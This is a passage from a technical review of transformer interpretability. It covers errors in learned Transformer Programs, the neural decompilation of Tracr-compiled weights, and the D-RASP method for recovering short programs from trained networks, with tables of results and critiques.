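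The labels come from the training data, which contained no input with seven equal values. Such inputs are easy to miss because they make up only 6 of the 279,936 possible inputs of seven values.

Failures of this kind can occur even when the correct label is available. Lee and colleagues ran a second network of the same size on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values. It was wrong on 42, including 36 in which a value appeared six times, although 6 was an available label. A random sample of 2,000 of these inputs would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing all 42.

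They then retrained the network with more inputs that contained large counts. All five retrained networks were correct on every one of the 335,922 inputs. One of them reaches the answer for seven "4"s in an unexpected way:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of the counts at all seven positions, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
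| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count itself favours 6. The program returns 7 only because a later head adds up the counts and the classifier gives this sum a large weight. A programmer would be unlikely to write a histogram this way, but the exhaustive check shows that the program works within the stated limits.

The same remedy failed for sorting. The first sorting program also scored perfectly on sampled inputs, yet it turned six "3"s into a "1" followed by five "3"s. Extra training inputs with large counts corrected the outputs for inputs made of six equal values, but raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48 over the 19,530 possible inputs. After about 30 exploratory training runs with different mixtures, one network made no errors, but Lee and colleagues don't count this as a reliable repair.

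### Correct counts and a wrong ranking

The most-freq task is to list the distinct values in an input from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the original program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second output, which should have been 3.

One numerical head has a rule to count the "4"s in the input for output positions 1 and 2. It correctly returns 4 at both positions. The classifier multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the result to the other contributions. A program trained on more data with more ties returned 4, 1, 1. In that program, the head correctly counts two "3"s.

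| Contribution at the second position | Original: answer 3 | Original: answer 4 | Retrained: answer 3 | Retrained: answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The correct count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, the other contributions favour the right answer, 3, but the count outweighs them. The original classifier uses the same weights at every output position, so the count of "4"s raises 4's score relative to 3's by about 7.1 points at both positions. That helps at position 1, where 4 is the right answer. At position 2, the other variables would have to outweigh the count, but they favour 3 by only 0.1.

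This breakdown explains the final choice but isn't a full causal test. The count also feeds into later components, whose contributions are included in "everything else", so removing the head from the network could change more than one row of the table.

### What the architecture allows and what training finds

Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand for seven of the nine tasks, so limited expressive power can't by itself explain the failures on those tasks. But some of the programs need large models. The one for adding n-digit numbers needs n + 2 layers, because a carry may have to pass through every digit.

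A network with as many layers as a known solution won't necessarily learn that solution. The handwritten bracket programs use six layers. When Lee and colleagues trained six-layer networks on Dyck-1, the best of five got 97.55 per cent of answers entirely right, compared with 98.60 per cent for the best shallower network. On Dyck-2, the extra depth raised the best score only from 95.75 to 96.50 per cent.

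Part of the difficulty comes from replacing blended choices with discrete ones. Suppose a gate gives a weight of 0.6 to a count of 5 and 0.4 to a count of 2. It outputs 3.8, and later components learn from that mixture. Once the gate selects only the first count, they receive 5, and what they learned may no longer apply.

On addition, one network got 90.50 per cent of whole answers right after 71 passes through the training data, while its choices were still blended. The program extracted then got only 14.16 per cent right. Lowering the temperature further gave the network time to adjust, but its accuracy was only 56.12 per cent after 500 passes. On double-histogram, five networks trained on improved data all peaked above 99.89 per cent, but their final scores were 32.01, 77.28, 92.10, 96.90 and 100 per cent.

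In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Discrete Transformer also learned to give the right answers before its choices became discrete, and the discrete version caught up as the temperature fell. When a large network for the spring task trained poorly, they fixed the problem by lowering the temperature more slowly. More time was not enough in the long addition run. The difference may come from the tasks, since most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks need only a few variables at each step.

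### Exact code and readable code

The extracted Transformer Programs are exact, so anyone can follow an input through them line by line, which makes some errors much easier to explain. With an ordinary transformer, a researcher could also notice that the label 7 was missing, but confirming that the network had counted correctly would take more work.

Understanding the whole algorithm is much harder. The two most-freq programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and each has 96 attention and feed-forward components. Lee and colleagues could explain why one answer was wrong, but they did not recover the ranking procedure in either program. Even the much smaller retrained histogram program uses its counts in a way that isn't clear from its individual lines.

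There is also limited evidence that reading the code improves programs. In the histogram case, the solver found the error and the code revealed the missing label, which suggested new training data. For most-freq, Lee and colleagues chose the new data after noticing that many errors involved ties, and analysed the code only later.

The researchers disagree about how to judge readability. Lai-Dang and colleagues use program length, though they concede that their programs can be complex enough to hinder human understanding. Zhang and colleagues simplify their code to short formulas that no longer match the network exactly. Lee and colleagues judge a program by whether they can trace its errors. None of the three papers tests human readers. Such a test could, for example, ask people to predict a program's output or find a planted bug, and compare their speed and accuracy with those of people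 who study an ordinary transformer. Short code may not require constraints during training, since *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports short, readable programs from small standard transformers.

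## Recovering programs from trained transformers

Decompilation reverses compilation by trying to recover a program from a network's weights. This is hard for trained networks because gradient descent leaves no record of the procedure the weights implement, if they implement one at all. Some researchers therefore began with weights that Tracr had compiled from known programs.

### Translating Tracr weights back into RASP

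In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to translate the weights of a compiled network into a RASP program.

The decompiler's training data came from randomly generated programs. Each program starts with `tokens` and `indices`, then repeatedly applies a random RASP instruction to existing variables until a single output remains. Discarding programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or quickly left about 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler reads a network's weight matrices one at a time, each labeled with its type, layer and head. It writes four symbols for each line of code, one for the instruction and three for its inputs.

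Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each symbol from the correct preceding symbols. In the second, it predicted each symbol from the ones it had already written. The table gives the results as percentages of programs.

| Result | Given the correct program so far | Given its own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30 | 26 |
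| Compiles | 60 | 91 |
| Computes the same function | 41 | 73 |

The paper's headline figures, over 30 per cent identical and over 70 per cent equivalent, come from different columns. Only the second column reflects real use, because people who need a decompiler don't have the correct program. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that equivalence is higher in that column because the decompiler's later output can stay consistent with its earlier output. Many programs can be written correctly in several ways. For example, `abs(x)` and `x if x > 0 else 0` give the same result when x is a count.

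Many of the functions computed by the test programs probably also appeared in the training data. Both sets came from the same generator, and in a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 5 per cent were duplicates and about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as some other program on 1,000 inputs.

These results provide little evidence about learned weights. Tracr's templates produce matrices that are mostly zeros, with a similar pattern for each use of an instruction, while trained matrices are dense and lack such patterns. The decompiler also can't simply be trained on learned weights instead, because it needs hundreds of thousands of networks with known programs, which come from compilation. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge the difference in weights and suggest compressed Tracr models as an intermediate step. They add that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters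 as the networks it decompiles, and that a person may need minutes to understand even a short recovered program.

### D-RASP: a dialect that keeps softmax

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, a 2026 conference paper by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, rewrites the network's equations as a very long program and then deletes as much of it as possible, rather than training a decompiler. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2024 framework that uses C-RASP to predict length generalization, so the paper is partly a test of their own theory.

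The target language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the current symbol and the current position in one-hot form. It has four kinds of instruction:

- `select` takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and gives every pair of positions the score q(i)ᵀ A k(s). A second form scores the keys alone.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, applies a softmax over the current and earlier positions, and averages a variable using the resulting weights.
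- Elementwise operations work as in RASP.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to give a score for each possible next symbol. The program adds these scores and applies a softmax, or a sigmoid if several symbols may be allowed at once.

D-RASP's main change from RASP is that selectors hold graded scores instead of true/false values, so it can also describe uneven attention, which C-RASP can't express directly.

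Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a restricted part of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Programs in this part don't use `pos`. They round the results of `aggregate` and of elementwise operations to a fixed number of bits, and every entry in their `select` and `project` parameters is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction.

The logarithms make it possible to replace attention with counting. If a head gives "(" a score of log 2 and ")" a score of 0, each "(" gets twice the weight of each ")", so the head's average depends on how twice the number of "(" compares with the number of ")", a comparison C-RASP can make. In the other direction, a D-RASP program can check whether ")" ever outnumbers "(" by averaging +1 for each "(" and −1 for each ")". The average may be tiny on a long input, but D-RASP rounds down, so a negative average stays negative.

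### Rewriting one layer exactly

The method applies to transformers built like GPT-2, which learn their position vectors. If E is the matrix of token vectors and P the matrix of position vectors, the residual stream starts as E·token + P·pos. With Q and K as the query and key matrices, a head in the first layer gives position s the following score when it reads from position i:

(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E·token(s) + P·pos(s))

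Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each becomes one `select` instruction.

| Query | Key | Matrix A | What an entry measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀQᵀKE | how strongly one symbol attends to another |
| token | position | EᵀQᵀKP | how strongly a symbol attends to a position |
| position | token | PᵀQᵀKE | how strongly a position attends to a symbol |
| position | position | PᵀQᵀKP | how strongly one position attends to another |

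The rows and columns of these matrices represent symbols and positions rather than the unlabeled dimensions of the residual stream. For a 26-letter alphabet, the first matrix is 26 × 26 whether the network's vectors have 16 entries or 256, and a reader can look up how strongly "b" attends to "a".

The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. The value matrix can wait until a later instruction uses the result, because multiplying by a matrix and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging first. For a network with one layer and one head, the whole program is as follows, leaving out the matrices:

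```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, token)
a2 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, pos)
m  = elementwise(token, pos, a1, a2)
prediction = softmax(project(token) + project(pos)
             + project(a1) + project(a2) + project(m))
```

The elementwise operation is simply the network's feed-forward layer, so at this stage the program contains a small neural network that nobody has explained.

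### The layer-norm assumption

The derivation above ignores layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. The division mixes the variables, so the score no longer separates into four independent terms. Suppose a token contributes (2, −2) to a vector. If nothing else contributes, the standard deviation is 2 and the token's share after division is (1, −1). If the position also contributes (4, −4), the standard deviation is 6 and the token's share shrinks to (0.33, −0.33).

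Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the division with a constant has almost no effect on the network's answers. Normalization is then linear, so they can absorb it into the matrices. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the network on every input. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to work without the division and lost little performance. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues want to explain the network as it is, so they don't retrain it. They fit the constants and check whether the network still behaves the same.

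### From 16 million lines to three

In deeper networks the exact program becomes enormous. Every head in a new layer can carry forward every existing variable, and each copy needs a variable of its own. With four heads, one variable becomes five. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into separate functions with one input each, which doubles the number again. The `select` instructions grow even faster, because every variable can be compared with every other. Their formula gives these sizes for networks with four heads per layer:

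| Layers | Variables | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Causal interventions like those in circuit discovery are used to shrink the program. Each connection has a gate, and when the gate is closed, the receiving component gets a vector that is the same for every input. Gradient descent trains the gates and these vectors together. The loss penalises both the number of open gates and any change in the network's predictions.

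They prune in stages to avoid writing out the millions of lines. They first prune connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers, where closing one gate removes many lines at once. They then split the remaining connections into individual paths and prune those, and finally prune the separate query–key terms.

In the last step, the researchers try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. For example, the identity matrix means "attend to the same symbol", and a "harden" function keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If a matrix has no match, they simplify it by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If a feed-forward function has no match, they feed it sample inputs and work out by eye what it does.

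Decompilation succeeds if some program reaches 90 per cent match accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. One different symbol in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch. The researchers describe the threshold as a matter of common sense, and they keep the shortest program that reaches it. That program can disagree with its network on up to one input in ten, even though the long program it came from was nearly exact.

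For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the pruned program has three lines, whether it comes from a one-layer network or from the four-layer network with 16 million:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty selector spreads attention evenly, so `a1` holds the share of each letter so far. The second line uses these shares directly as scores, and the program outputs the letter with the largest share.

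### A program for nested brackets

Another network learned round brackets nested at most four deep. It has one layer, two heads and vectors with 256 entries. The task is to list, after each symbol, which symbols may come next. The extracted program again starts with an even average, followed by one elementwise operation that turns the shares into scores. Tests on sample inputs show that the operation follows three rules:

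- "(" is allowed if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than four times the share of the BOS token.
- ")" is allowed if "(" has a larger share than ")".
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The BOS token's share stands for the number 1, as in the counting programs for RASP and C-RASP. Dividing the difference between the bracket shares by the BOS share gives the current depth.

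| | BOS | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of BOS | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Share of "(" | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 4/6 |
| Share of ")" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "(" allowed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ")" allowed | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| May end | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The program agrees with the network on 99 per cent of inputs. It is simpler than the C-RASP program for the same language because it does not check for closing brackets that come too early, and it would therefore allow "())(" to end. The network saw only valid strings in training, so it did not have to detect this error. It learned only to continue valid strings, which takes one level of counting, whereas recognising them takes two.

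The three rules are also the researchers' interpretation of the elementwise operation. No function in the library matched it, so line two of the program is still a piece of the original network. This is common across the published programs, where library functions replaced only 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the feed-forward operations.

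Several other programs match earlier predictions more closely. The program for copying distinct tokens is an induction head, as Zhou and colleagues had proposed. The sorting program attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than the current one and then hardens the result, which is a soft version of Zhou and colleagues' rule "take the smallest of the larger numbers". The method also revealed a change during training that accuracy would have hidden. One network was trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. At step 3,300 it was almost perfect and matched the last two symbols with two separate attention scores. By the end of training its accuracy was about the same, but a feed-forward layer now combined three symbols into one variable before matching.

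### Which networks decompile

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The networks had one, two or four layers, with one, two or four heads per layer, and vectors of 16, 64 or 256 entries. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens. A network counted as generalizing if it got at least 90 per cent of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens entirely right. For each task, they kept at least the network that generalized best.

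| Tasks | Generalizes, decompiled | Generalizes, not decompiled | Doesn't generalize, decompiled | Doesn't generalize, not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The three algorithmic failures are parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, all of which lie outside C-RASP.

Comparing networks trained on the same task is more informative, because it rules out the possibility that some tasks are easier both to learn and to decompile. A two-layer network trained to copy distinct tokens generalized, and the method decompiled it. A four-layer network trained on the same task got every short input right but no input of 101 to 150 tokens, and the method failed on it. Across all the networks for the algorithmic tasks, including extra sizes and checkpoints saved during training, the method decompiled all 13 that generalized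 and none of the 18 that did not, though ten of the 18 were checkpoints from just two training runs.

Exceptions appeared when the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting points:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
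| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Generalization and decompilation are strongly linked, but at least six of the 80 networks are exceptions. Two of the networks for interleaved majorities and at least one for reversing were decompiled but did not generalize, and at least three for copying without repeated pairs generalized but were not decompiled.

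The last column supports the claim that the method finds algorithms rather than accidents of one network. After pruning, the ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task had seven different circuits, but they all yielded the same program because a program doesn't record which head performs an operation. Pruning the same network with different settings also gave similar results. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that passed the threshold produced the same program. Readers can browse the alternatives on the project's website, *Decompiling Transformers*.

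### What a failed decompilation means

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues take the failures to show that networks which don't generalize rely on tangled mechanisms with no short program. By their own theorem, though, every network that meets the layer-norm assumption has a D-RASP program, so a failure can at most mean that no short one exists. It could also mean that the method missed a short program.

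The library of simple functions does not cause these failures, because the researchers use it only after pruning and keep any operation it can't replace. The replacements make programs more readable but sometimes less accurate. They lowered match accuracy from 92 to 80 per cent for one interleaved majorities program and from 94 to 86 per cent for one counting program, so the readable versions of both fall below the threshold.

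The layer-norm assumption is a much more likely cause, because every failure in the two main lists of results occurred at the step that relies on it. Five of the 14 networks that generalized on formal languages failed there. One of the five languages resembles the FlipFlop memory task and has no C-RASP program, so theory predicts its failure. Another consists of round brackets nested at most three deep. The networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 were all decompiled, and changing one number in the depth-4 program gives a correct program for depth 3. The depth-3 network was perfect at all tested lengths. It may use a different method from the networks for other depths, or it may just as well use the same method in a way that depends on normalization.

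The checkpoints raise the same doubt. At step 1,400, the network that copies distinct tokens was right on 99 per cent of inputs of 51 to 100 tokens and 81 per cent of longer ones. A network this accurate probably had some general copying procedure, yet decompilation failed until training was complete. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues conclude only that normalization mattered until then.

They also pruned the failed networks with normal layer normalization left in place. Most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections, which supports the idea that their mechanisms really are more tangled. This test covered only connections between whole components, so it is less fine-grained than the full method.

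The range of inputs also causes a problem, because a program has to match its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those on which the network fails. A network could run a clean algorithm up to 50 tokens and produce nonsense on longer inputs, which no short program would reproduce. The researchers tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three could be pruned successfully and three still failed almost completely. So for half of these networks, the failure over the full range didn't mean that they lacked a simple procedure at the lengths they were trained on.

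Finally, the search uses gradient descent, which can miss a good solution. Successful runs agree with each other, which suggests that the search is stable when it works, but we can't tell from this how often it misses an existing program. One way to measure this would be to run the method on networks trained to follow a known program, such as those in InterpBench, as long as those networks include layer normalization.

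Recovering a program is much stronger evidence than failing to recover one. A pruned D-RASP program consists mostly of the network's own operations and must also work at three times the training length, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler writes a new program that may share only its outputs with the network. The successful D-RASP recoveries therefore support the view that networks that generalize often run short RASP-like programs, which earlier behavioural experiments could only suggest.

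### Language models

Each of these networks learned a single artificial task, and the largest had four layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short program, because its training data cover so much grammar and factual knowledge. They consider it plausible that a model contains short programs for particular tasks, and point to induction heads, which match their copying program, but they leave testing this idea to future work.

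Such a test would face several obstacles. Most current language models use other position encodings, such as rotary ones, so the split into token and position terms would have to change. The exact program would also be far larger. By the formula above, GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it has to remove nearly all of them before anyone can read the rest. Fine-tuning a model to work without the division in layer normalization would remove another obstacle, but the recovered program would then describe the fine-tuned model and not necessarily the original.
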